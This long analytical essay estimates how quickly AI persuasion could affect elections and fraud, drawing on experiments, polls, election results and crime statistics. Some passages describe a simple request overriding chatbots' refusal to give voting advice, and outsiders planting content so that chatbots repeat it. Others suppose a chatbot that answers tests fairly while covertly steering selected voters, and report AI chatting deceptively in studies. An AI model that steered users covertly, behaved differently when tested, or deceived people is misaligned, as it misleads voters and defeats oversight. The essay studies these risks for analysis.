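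The researchers made no such reduction for the chatbot. If 14% of the video's effect survived, which was the experts' median estimate, the video would persuade about one viewer in 143 and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, a small fraction of the chatbot's cost. The price of 5 cents per view came from political practitioners who had bought advertising in the 2024 election, but Google's data put it below 1 cent. At that lower price, the $100 per persuaded voter would fall to between $5 and $16, even if only 1% of the effect survived. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people on Prolific were more willing to engage with it than people who came from Meta.

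Better models lower the cost of persuading voters with chatbots, but not decisively. In Chen and colleagues' later experiment, newer chatbots raised support for the same policy by about 20 points instead of 13. If the same share of that effect lasted, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, to between $31 and $47.

The estimate is therefore weak evidence that AI persuades voters more cheaply than advertising does, but the same tests give better evidence about how many people AI can reach. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar, only 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500 voters. If half of all American adults saw the Meta advertisement, about 1.1 million would talk to the chatbot and 57,000 would be persuaded. Even that may be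 too high, because the advertisements came from a university, and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organisations.

### From one conversation to an electorate

Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points months later. If 5% of an electorate had one conversation each with an AI as persuasive as the one that beat the experts, the average shift across the electorate would be about 0.65 points (0.05 × 12.9), falling to about 0.1 points months later.

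An opponent can cancel most of the effect of one side's AI persuasion. If one side reaches 5% of the electorate, the other reaches 4% with an equally good AI, and the effects subtract, the net effect is the same as if the first side had reached 1% unopposed.

| | Just after the conversations | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| One side reaches 5% of the electorate | 0.65 points | 0.10 points |
| The other side then reaches 4% | 0.13 points | 0.02 points |
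| Reach needed for an average shift of 1 point, with no opponent | 8% | 53% |

These figures are points on an attitude scale, not votes. Because the effect fades, a campaign would do best to hold its conversations shortly before polling day. But other campaigns want voters' attention in the same few weeks, and advertising prices rise as an election approaches.

Money alone is unlikely to stop a large campaign. Five per cent of American adults is about 13 million people, and talking to them at $2.64 per conversation would cost about $34 million, a tiny part of the more than $15 billion spent in the 2024 election cycle. But the price would rise. Only about one in 80 of the people who saw the offer of a dollar said anything to the chatbot, so a campaign would soon run out of willing people and have to pay more for reluctant ones. Those who do respond may also be unusually interested in politics,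 and such people often have firmer opinions.

### Voters who start the conversation

Voters increasingly go to AI themselves, whereas these sums assume that the persuader has to seek them out. According to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours one evening in September 2026 going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He gave it far more attention than a campaign can usually expect from a voter, telling it which kinds of Republican he would vote for, asking about the Senate candidates and steering it towards the issues he cared about.

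Six leading chatbots together had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures reported by NPR. That is roughly a fifth of all American adults, though most of their searches presumably have nothing to do with politics.

Surveys about elections find smaller but substantial numbers. In the week before the 2024 British general election, about 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI to find political information relevant to their vote, according to the AI Security Institute, as quoted in the BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*. Fewer people use it to decide how to vote. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that nearly 5% of voters had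 used a chatbot this way before the UK's local elections in May 2026, and one in seven was open to doing so. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to use chatbot voting advice for the October 2025 parliamentary election.

Young people use AI for political information more than older people do. In the Scottish parliamentary election of May 2026, more than one in ten voters under 25 used AI to inform their choice, and a quarter of those aged 25 to 34 often used it for information about the campaign, according to the University of Strathclyde's *More than one in 10 voters under 25 used AI*.

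In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 people in the United States, 15% were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for conversations with friends, family or colleagues, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* The pollsters recruited respondents through online advertisements and text messages, so the poll may underrepresent people who spend little time online.

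The British figure of nearly 5% is close to the 5% in the arithmetic above, and no campaign had to pay for it. But the 12.9 points measure the effect of a model that researchers instructed to argue for one side, and these voters had not talked to such a model. A voter who asks for a table of candidates' positions may just become better informed. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) supports this possibility. It also cites a survey in which people trusted AI about as much as they trusted politicians and advertising executives, so many users may treat AI's advice with some suspicion.

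An ordinary chatbot may also be more likely to agree with voters than to change their minds. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser" that speaks well of whatever he leans towards. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects people's experience of the world, told NPR that voters may become more confident without learning more. If conservatives become more conservative and liberals more liberal, the electorate's average view hardly changes, but the country may be more divided.

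### What the chatbots recommend

A chatbot can distort an election without anyone intending it to. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that match voters with parties. The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot, according to the authority's *AP warns* (2025). The chatbots almost never mentioned some other parties, including the centre-right CDA, even when a user's answers matched a party's positions exactly. The authority said that this bias was not deliberate and resulted from the way chatbots work, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*.

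The authority repeated the exercise with five chatbots before the municipal elections of March 2026. ANP's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP* reports that the chatbots' first choice was a local party only 1% of the time, although local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous municipal elections. The authority says this is because the text that companies use to train their models contains less material about local parties. The chatbots declined only 7% of requests for advice, according to Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies*.

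Advice like this could matter in the Netherlands, where small changes in the vote can shift seats. Suppose that 10% of Dutch voters ask a chatbot and that a fifth of them, an invented share, vote for a party they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. That is 2% of all votes, or about three of the 150 seats in parliament. But PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, which the chatbots recommended, both lost seats in October 2025. They might have lost more without the chatbots, but the recommendations weren't enough for either party to win.

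American chatbots also give voting advice with little prompting. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters posed as three New York voters, one liberal, one independent and one conservative, and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, every chatbot except Google's Gemini supplied one for the liberal and the conservative. A list that matches what the voter asked for isn't manipulation, but the experiment shows that a simple request can overcome a chatbot's refusal to recommend candidates.

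Some wrong answers from chatbots could make a person miss the chance to vote without changing their opinions. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and search tools before the midterms and found that 5.9% of their answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter. Anthropic's Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that some of the tests used a technical connection on which certain safeguards may not have been active, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results from the ordinary website. These errors would disrupt an election only if they mainly affected one side's voters, or if there were enough of them to make people doubt the result.

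### Outsiders who want the chatbot to repeat them

A campaign or foreign government can try to influence a popular chatbot's answers without controlling it, by publishing material that the chatbot may find online and repeat. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, and NPR reports that campaigns and influence operations do it. A strategist at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, said that a chatbot's answer about a candidate may simply "reflect who worked hardest to get into it".

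Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a harmless example from Denver. When voters asked about a race for the board of the regional transit district, chatbots didn't recognise it as a real office. One candidate arranged profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents, so that the site would list the race and chatbots would have information about it.

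Someone could use the same method to smear the other candidates, and obscure races look especially vulnerable because a chatbot has few other sources to use. The pre-midterm tests also found that chatbots tended to cite less trustworthy sources when people asked about attacks on a candidate. In a national race, however, a planted article competes with thousands of others. Whoever planted it can't control whether a chatbot uses it or what the chatbot says next, and a developer can stop using a source at any time. Planting material is therefore a slow and unreliable way to reach voters, though it costs much less than finding 13 million people who are willing to talk.

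Advertising could give outsiders a more dependable way to reach chatbot users. Erikson, writing in July 2026, notes that OpenAI is testing advertisements in ChatGPT and worries that chatbots could one day include sponsored political content in their answers. People may not notice such content. In a 2024 experiment by Brian Tang and colleagues at the University of Michigan, 179 people used a chatbot whose answers contained no advertisements, labelled advertisements, or unlabelled ones. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned about the advertisements, they found them manipulative and intrusive.

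Those advertisements were for products, and getting someone to consider a brand of running shoe is much easier than getting them to switch parties. But the experiment suggests that people don't automatically become wary when a chatbot's answer serves someone else's interests. A company that sold political placements of this kind would be selling access to its existing users. The cost estimates of Zhongren Chen and colleagues would no longer apply, because those voters would already be talking to the chatbot.

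### Why an owner could move faster

A company that runs a popular chatbot can reach its users with a single update, so it doesn't need to advertise or plant articles to find an audience. AI persuasion can spread to those users once that one company decides to use it.

Opponents are also less able to offset the influence of a chatbot's owner. Two campaigns that use the same model may cancel each other out, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the model's supplier could still tilt the contest by deciding which positions the model will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access. Only another chatbot with a similar audience and the opposite bias would cancel the owner's influence. It also matters less that the effects of persuasion fade, since many people consult a chatbot just before they vote, and daily users can hear the same slant repeatedly.

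The effect could still be small. Suppose that 13% of voters look for election information on chatbots, as in Britain in 2024, and that half of them use the same company's product. If the company steers them openly and moves them by the full 12.9 points, the average shift across the electorate is 0.065 × 12.9, or about 0.8 points. The company would probably have to be subtler to avoid getting caught, and if subtle steering moved people by 3 points, the average shift would be only 0.2 points. The market share and the 3 points are invented, but on these figures even an owner would need many more voters to rely on its chatbot before it could change anything except a close result.

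Disruption could come much sooner from an owner than from an outsider because the owner already has an audience. An outsider's campaign has to build one over months or years, while an owner with a persuasive model could begin within hours of deciding to. The speeds at which past technologies spread may help predict how fast a campaign would grow, but they are little help in predicting when, or whether, a handful of executives will make such a decision.

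Someone other than the company that owns a chatbot could decide to use it for political persuasion. Chen and colleagues warn that malicious actors could gain control of the systems people rely on for political advice. Erikson adds that most popular chatbots are American, so the US government could interfere in foreign elections by giving orders to the companies that own them.

### Whether any provider has done it

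There is little evidence that providers have used this power, and what exists is hard to interpret. The Dutch tests found a strong bias, but it was accidental. Erikson's main example of an owner's influence is Elon Musk's Grok, which its developers trained not to avoid being "politically incorrect" and which has produced racist and antisemitic material. That training choice had political consequences, but Musk had advertised Grok's attitude openly, which is quite different from covertly steering voters towards a party.

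In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. One edit altered Grok's replies almost immediately, which supports the argument that anyone with the right access could act quickly. But the replies were so bizarre that users soon noticed.

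None of these cases shows that a provider tried to change an election result, let alone succeeded. The best evidence that such an attempt could work comes from Lin and colleagues' election experiments, although their participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published election policies before the midterms. OpenAI's policy says that ChatGPT is designed to avoid concealing relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge users in a particular direction. According to NPR, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns Grok, did not publish one, and Meta's policy doesn't mention its chatbot.

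Outsiders can't easily check these promises, because companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources. Researchers can detect a large bias towards one party by asking a chatbot the same questions many times, as the Dutch authority did, but they will find it harder to tell whether the bias is deliberate. They could also miss a chatbot that answers test questions fairly and steers only certain users, such as undecided voters in a marginal district whose opinions it has learned from months of conversation.

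## How fast campaigns and governments have taken it up

Campaigns and governments have quickly adopted AI to make pictures, videos and bulk text. They have been much slower to use it for conversation, the form that persuaded people best in experiments. How much they use AI also doesn't show how well it works, since a party can spend millions of dollars on AI-generated advertisements and still lose.

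### Predictions for 2024

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted that language models would draw more people into running influence operations, make the operations bigger and cheaper, and make their messages more credible and harder to detect. In December 2023 the head of Civox, which sold phone calls made by a talking AI, said his company would soon make at least 100,000 calls a day. He said this was coming for the 2024 election "in a very big way", according to The Nation (2024).

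Some of the best-known uses of AI in that election were closer to publicity stunts. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) describes two long-shot challengers debating an AI imitation of Congressman Don Beyer after he declined to take part. Jason Palmer, who campaigned with AI avatars, beat Joe Biden in the Democratic primary in American Samoa, where fewer than a hundred people voted.

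At the end of 2024, technology companies reported that little had gone wrong. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network analysis firm Graphika, compares their reviews with the earlier predictions. Meta concluded that any impact of deepfakes and AI disinformation had been "modest and limited in scope". Anthropic found that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of the use of its models, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US election.

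Both companies were judging their own products, and a small share of a popular product's use can still be many conversations. ChatGPT also refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American politicians in the month before the election, and Meta's image generator refused 590,000. Many of the people refused may have wanted a joke picture, and others could have turned to an open-weight model. Still, American campaigns seem to have used AI so little in 2024 that the election barely tested its effect.

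### Influence operations with few real readers

Foreign influence operations adopted AI sooner than most American campaigns did. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine operations that used it, most of them linked to Russia or China. AI had made the operators faster and more productive, but also careless. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, used language models to rewrite articles from real news sites and set up more than 200 websites in 2025, but its operators sometimes left their instructions to the AI in the published text. Falsos Amigos disguised articles from Chinese state television as independent news, but some of the pictures it ran with them showed the broadcaster's logo. Judging by public likes, comments and shares, few real people noticed.

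Some evidence suggests a wider reach. The YouTube channels of Shadow Play, a pro-China network, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount these figures because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts, but people often watch videos without commenting. They also mention that the French agency for detecting foreign digital interference considered CopyCop highly visible. The operations that researchers catch are probably cruder than the ones they miss, because clumsy text and stray logos give an operation away.

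Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a Russia-aligned operation called Undercut spread AI-generated cartoons and AI-enhanced videos on TikTok and X. It used them to accuse President Maia Sandu and her party of corruption and of interfering in the election. Graphika traced the material to Undercut and found that the only accounts engaging with it belonged to the operation or regularly promoted its content. Sandu's party won. This is good evidence that Undercut's posts failed, but it doesn't show that every Russian effort in Moldova failed.

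The allegations about Taiwan are more dramatic but less well established. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates fake personas. In a Lawfare podcast, researchers discussed its use against protesters in Hong Kong in 2020 and in Taiwan's 2024 election. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy seems to be using generative AI in both places. But three months later, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had still seen no compelling evidence of such a sophisticated campaign. Internal documents can exaggerate what a product does, and these are better evidence of GoLaxy's ambitions than of any effect on Taiwanese voters.

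AI developers' reports on misuse mostly describe AI doing office work. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, cites a September 2026 report by Anthropic. Propagandists working for the Iranian state used its chatbot, Claude, to help write down the principles behind their influence campaigns and to help plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to write large numbers of articles. DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign propaganda, but thinks it is still uncertain whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

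OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an Iran-linked operation had published about 100 articles under invented names since July 2025, according to CNA. Most were about relations between Iran and the United States, not the midterms. That October, the Russian operation Doppelgänger aimed more than 150,000 posts on X at American, Israeli and French elections, and used over 1,000 bots to promote them. Neither operation is reported to have used AI to hold long private conversations with voters.

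### $187 million of advertisements

American campaigns adopted AI-generated advertising within one election cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count.

| Period covered | AI advertisements identified | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 election cycle | No count reported | Less than $50,000 |
| 2026 cycle, to late May | 33 | About $20 million |
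| To early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| To 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million |
| To the last weekend before the vote | Close to 300 | More than $187 million |

Most of this money paid to show the advertisements, not to make them. AI made them cheaper to produce, and one ad maker said it could now generate a scene for $200,000 that once cost $2 million to film, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). The researchers found the advertisements through news reports, AI labels and their own viewing, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). They certainly missed some. They published their first count in May 2026, so they may have missed even more in 2024, but that could hardly explain such a large increase.

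Even so, most spending went to conventional advertising. Campaigns had spent almost $3 billion on political advertisements by 9 August, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). The AI advertisements identified by early September cost less than 3% of that.

NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* reports that more than 90% of spending on AI advertising supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Michigan, Mike Rogers lost to Abdul El-Sayed after running an advertisement that showed El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians inside a Trojan horse. Talarico beat Ken Paxton in Texas, and Democrats won nationally by a landslide.

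Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thinks many of the advertisements were too absurd to work and that real people telling true stories are more convincing. A programmer in Dallas told NHPR he remembered thinking an AI advertisement was obviously fake, but not what was in it. The use of AI may itself also put voters off. UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 73% of people said it was unacceptable for campaigns to create images or videos with AI, and 95% objected to attributing invented words to an opponent. Researchers at New York University suggested before the election that such advertisements were probably better at mobilising supporters or raising money than at changing anyone's choice of candidate.

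Nobody has shown which of these explanations is right. The absurd advertisements may be the ones that people noticed. NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) reports that only 27% of the AI-generated advertisements identified by October carried an AI label, and a realistic advertisement without a label could easily have been missed.

Republicans also had an unpopular president and voters worried about the cost of living, so they might have lost by more without the advertisements. Paxton had earlier won the Republican primary against Senator John Cornyn after an AI advertisement showed Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Neither that victory nor his later defeat proves whether AI advertising works.

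### Bots that text voters

A few companies now offer campaigns something much closer to what researchers tested. Convos, whose AI holds text conversations with voters, started in 2025 and worked with ten campaigns that year. It aimed for more than 100 clients in 2026 and had about half that number by July, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). This growth is fast but started from a very low base. The company serves local, state and congressional candidates.

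A human usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Campaigns load it with speeches, press releases and other approved material. One firm, Vector Political, trains its AI to imitate deep canvassing, in which a canvasser has a long, sympathetic conversation instead of reciting a script. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but adopted it because he wanted voters to feel heard, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

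Parsi's reason suggests that campaigns use AI differently from the way the experiments did. The researchers told their AI to change people's minds, whereas campaign bots often answer questions or find out what voters care about, and only sometimes try to persuade them.

Vector says it sent more than 3 million texts and had more than 35,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every 86 texts. It also says that 5 to 10% of people respond and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The number of conversations seems low for that response rate, perhaps because many people received several texts or sent a reply too short to count as a conversation. All of these figures come from Vector, which sells the service, and none of them measures whether anyone's vote changed.

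The number of conversations alone limits their possible effect. Suppose 100 campaigns each had 35,000 conversations, as many as Vector had for all its clients together, and each conversation moved a different person by the full 12.9 points that AI achieved against the experts. Those 3.5 million conversations would reach about 1.3% of American adults and shift the national average by 0.17 points on the attitude scale. If one campaign had 35,000 such conversations in a congressional district with 600,000 adults, the average there would shift by about 0.75 points, which could matter in a very close race.

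AI phone calls have spread even more slowly than Civox predicted. A congressional candidate in Pennsylvania used a conversational AI caller in 2023, but Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a Republican operative still described phone agents that persuade voters as something for the future. Republicans were mainly using AI to simulate voters' reactions to events and to scan social media for trends. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work in Republican politics and at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns seemed to be "still very much in the experimental stage" with AI texting.

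### A fake that chatbots repeated

PolitiFact reports that openly sponsored AI advertisements targeted Talarico, including six from the group Citizens for Sanity. The most serious fake about him was posted covertly on X on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. In the video, which was probably AI-generated, a supposed former student falsely accused Talarico, once a teacher, of sexual assault.

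More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. About 12 hours after it appeared, it was reposted by three large accounts that Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group, had used before, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026). Graphika and other researchers attributed the video to Storm-1516, which had spread a similar lie about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024.

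The next morning, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked chatbots about the accusation. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated it as fact or without correcting it. So did the AI Overview in Google's search results, which cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt attributes these answers to a data void, the period after a claim appears and before a reliable source rebuts it. She isn't sure that Storm-1516 was trying to influence chatbots.

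Other tests fit this explanation. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that in August, chatbots mostly debunked false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. But when researchers deliberately asked about subjects with little mainstream coverage, Claude and a model from the French company Mistral repeated contested or false claims from pro-Kremlin sites in about 70% of the relevant answers (Global Disinformation Index, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026).

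Reliable information can also be scarcer in some languages. A NATO research centre studied 31,739 AI answers about the Latvian and Swedish elections. In Latvia, 34.6% of the answers in Russian cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 4% of those in Latvian, according to Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* (2026). An AI can cite such a source without repeating its propaganda, and the study didn't show that any voter changed their mind.

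Brandt argues that chatbots made the lie about Talarico seem more authoritative and brought it to a broader audience than a social media post could. The added authority is plausible, but the size of the audience is unknown because nobody has reported how many voters asked a chatbot about the lie. The video's views on X also don't show how many Texans believed it. Talarico won, though the video may still have lost him some votes.

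### How large an effect could go unnoticed

A shift of half a point in a national election would be very hard to detect. If a lottery had assigned AI texting to half of the 435 U.S. House districts, and district results differed from forecasts with a standard deviation of 5 points, researchers comparing the two halves would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.3 points. To detect half a point, they would need more than 3,000 districts. Real campaigns also choose where to use AI, often in close races or where they are short of volunteers, which makes its effect harder to isolate.

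The midterms rule out a very large benefit to Republicans from AI advertising. More than half of the spending in Wesleyan's count was added after early September, so a large effect should have appeared as a late movement towards Republicans. Instead, many polls predicted a Democratic landslide, and Democrats did about four points better in key races than the polls had suggested. If the advertisements had moved those races five points towards Republicans after the final polls, Democrats would have beaten the polls by about nine points without them, which is hard to believe. A late swing of ten points is even less plausible. An effect of one or two points is still possible, in either direction, since the advertisements may have annoyed more voters than they persuaded.

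These limits don't apply to conversational AI, because campaigns have reported far too few conversations to change a national result. The midterms are therefore better evidence of how slowly campaigns adopted it than of how well it would work if they used it widely.

Evidence of secret operations may also appear later. Facebook didn't disclose the Russian advertisements from the 2016 election until September 2017. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that people targeted by such operations have a reason to keep quiet about them. Investigators may also be finding less than before. The Trump administration has scaled back its work against foreign disinformation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes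 weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry.

Researchers would be especially likely to miss private conversations, because these leave no public likes or shares to count. But the election results rule out a secret operation that gave Republicans a huge late swing, unless something else cancelled it out. A secret operation could still have helped Democrats, who did better than the polls suggested, although US intelligence agencies found that foreign efforts to sway the election appeared minimal overall.

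## Whether fraud and personal relationships are affected sooner

Manipulation may do serious harm sooner where the manipulator can profit from each victim separately. Suppose an AI contacts 100,000 people and persuades ten of them. Ten voters would be 0.01% of the people contacted, far too few to matter in most elections. But ten victims of romance fraud might lose about $400,000 in total, based on the average loss of about $40,000 per complaint in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

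Much of what slows political persuasion hardly matters to a fraudster. The effect only has to last until the victim has sent the money, and no opposing campaign cancels it out. A fraudster can also spend weeks on one person, which a campaign with millions of voters to reach cannot. The law also deters few fraudsters. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance scams that lead to fake investments.

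But fraudsters had all these advantages before AI. How soon fraud is affected therefore depends on how much more they steal with AI than they would have without it, which official figures are poorly suited to measuring.

### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. About 22,000 of the complaints involved AI.

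| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and fake family emergencies | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise (such as posing as a company's boss) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints, including other types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

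The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. This misses victims who never realised that a chatbot was writing to them. It would also include someone who lost money to a fake company that claimed to trade stocks with AI, even if a human handled all the communication. That may be one reason why the AI-related share is highest for investment fraud. The FBI takes the gap between AI-related and total investment losses as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap would also exist if most fraudsters didn't need AI.

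The FBI's comparison with earlier years shows that it didn't record AI involvement in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend in AI-related fraud to examine yet. Total losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, an increase of 145%, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that period. They roughly doubled over the next three years. If a doubling of annual losses counts as disruption, fraud disrupted the United States before most criminals could have used a chatbot.

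Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if criminals could not have stolen any of the $893 million without AI, that would explain only about a fifth of the increase. AI's true contribution could be larger if many victims did not notice that AI was used, so it may still have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off.

Romance fraud should be an early sign because it depends so heavily on conversation. Among Americans over 60, reported losses to it rose by 9% in 2024 and by 50% in 2025. That acceleration is consistent with better chatbots, but this age group's losses to all types of crime rose slightly faster in 2025, by 59%.

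### British and European figures

British banks separate fraud in which criminals persuade the victim to make a payment from fraud in which they take the money without permission. Losses to the first kind rose 19% in 2025, to £576 million, while losses to all payment fraud rose just 4%, to £1.28 billion, according to Financial Planning Today's *Crooks steal £1.3bn through payment fraud*. Losses to the second kind must therefore have fallen by roughly 6%.

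This pattern is consistent with AI making criminals more persuasive, but also with banks getting better at protecting cards and accounts, so that criminals turned to tricking customers instead. The types of scam that grew don't show which explanation is right. Romance fraud rose by 23%, but purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, rose by 20% and need little conversation. Investment fraud losses rose by 40% and cases by 26%, so the average loss per case grew by about 11%.

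These figures leave out attempts that failed. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts a case only if someone lost money, so even a large number of AI-written messages that fooled nobody would not show up.

European police are more willing to blame AI. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the agency's yearly assessment of cybercrime, refers to an "online fraud epidemic". The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy* reports that Europol also thinks criminals increasingly use generative AI to tailor their scams and automate fraud. This doesn't show how much more money criminals make by using AI.

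Interpol says reported fraud in Europe rose by almost 70% in 2025, and it expects fraud to "escalate significantly" over the next three to five years, mainly because of AI and deepfakes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Interpol*. Few official bodies have given a timeframe for the harm from AI manipulation. The 70% is a rise in reported fraud from every cause, and it can't be compared directly with Britain's 4%, which is a rise in the amount stolen.

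### ChatGPT in the scam compounds

Interviews with scam workers give better evidence that criminals adopt AI quickly. Criminal syndicates run many romance scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked workers to befriend strangers online. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, most of them low-level workers who had been trafficked. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day to translate and polish messages and draft replies.

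Scam compounds made AI part of their daily routine within about two years of ChatGPT's release, while political campaigns were still experimenting with AI conversation in 2026. The adoption step seems to be shorter for fraud, as one would expect, since the compounds pay many people to type messages and don't have to worry about offending voters.

But the compounds had not handed whole relationships over to AI. Insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to the models. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, mostly by following scripts. Senior staff then took over to get the money, a task insiders thought too important to leave to a machine.

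Gressel and colleagues believe that full automation is inevitable as models become cheaper and police raid more compounds. Automating the early stages would save labour, but it might not increase thefts in proportion. If AI tripled the number of victims who were ready to pay, senior staff would have three times as much work, and the gang would have to launder three times as much money. The number of people with savings who will trust a stranger online is also limited. At first, AI could therefore make scams cheaper to run without making the industry much larger, so the syndicates' profits would rise but the effect would be hard to see in victims' losses.

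### AI against human fraudsters

Experiments suggest that AI could match people at some kinds of fraud by 2024. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into clicking a harmful link, on 101 people. AI working alone got 54% of its recipients to click, the same share as human experts. AI with human help got 56%, and the emails sent to a control group got 12%.

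The study had only about 25 people in each of its four groups, so it could have missed a difference of 20 points between AI and the experts. Clicking a link also doesn't mean that someone will lose their savings. Still, the result suggests that a gang could use AI to write phishing emails about as well as an expert, without hiring one.

Personalisation, which added little to political persuasion, may be more useful in fraud. A fraudulent email has to look as if it comes from someone with a reason to write, whereas a voter can judge an argument about taxes without knowing who wrote it. About 40% of the people who received AI emails said personalisation had made them trust the message more, compared with about 20% of those who received the experts' emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated 35 AI-written emails and were less suspicious of those that seemed more personal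 (correlation −0.49). These participants were only rating examples, though, and might have behaved differently with their own inboxes.

Gressel and colleagues ran a longer test. They told 22 volunteers that they would get to know two people over WhatsApp, but didn't say that one was an AI. The volunteers chatted with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. They trusted the AI more and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human.

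That difference amounts to about six people. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app for the AI and a puzzle app for the human, and some volunteers may have found one more useful. Nobody risked any money. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal work. A scammer with months of practice, or one who faces a beating for missing a quota, would probably try harder.

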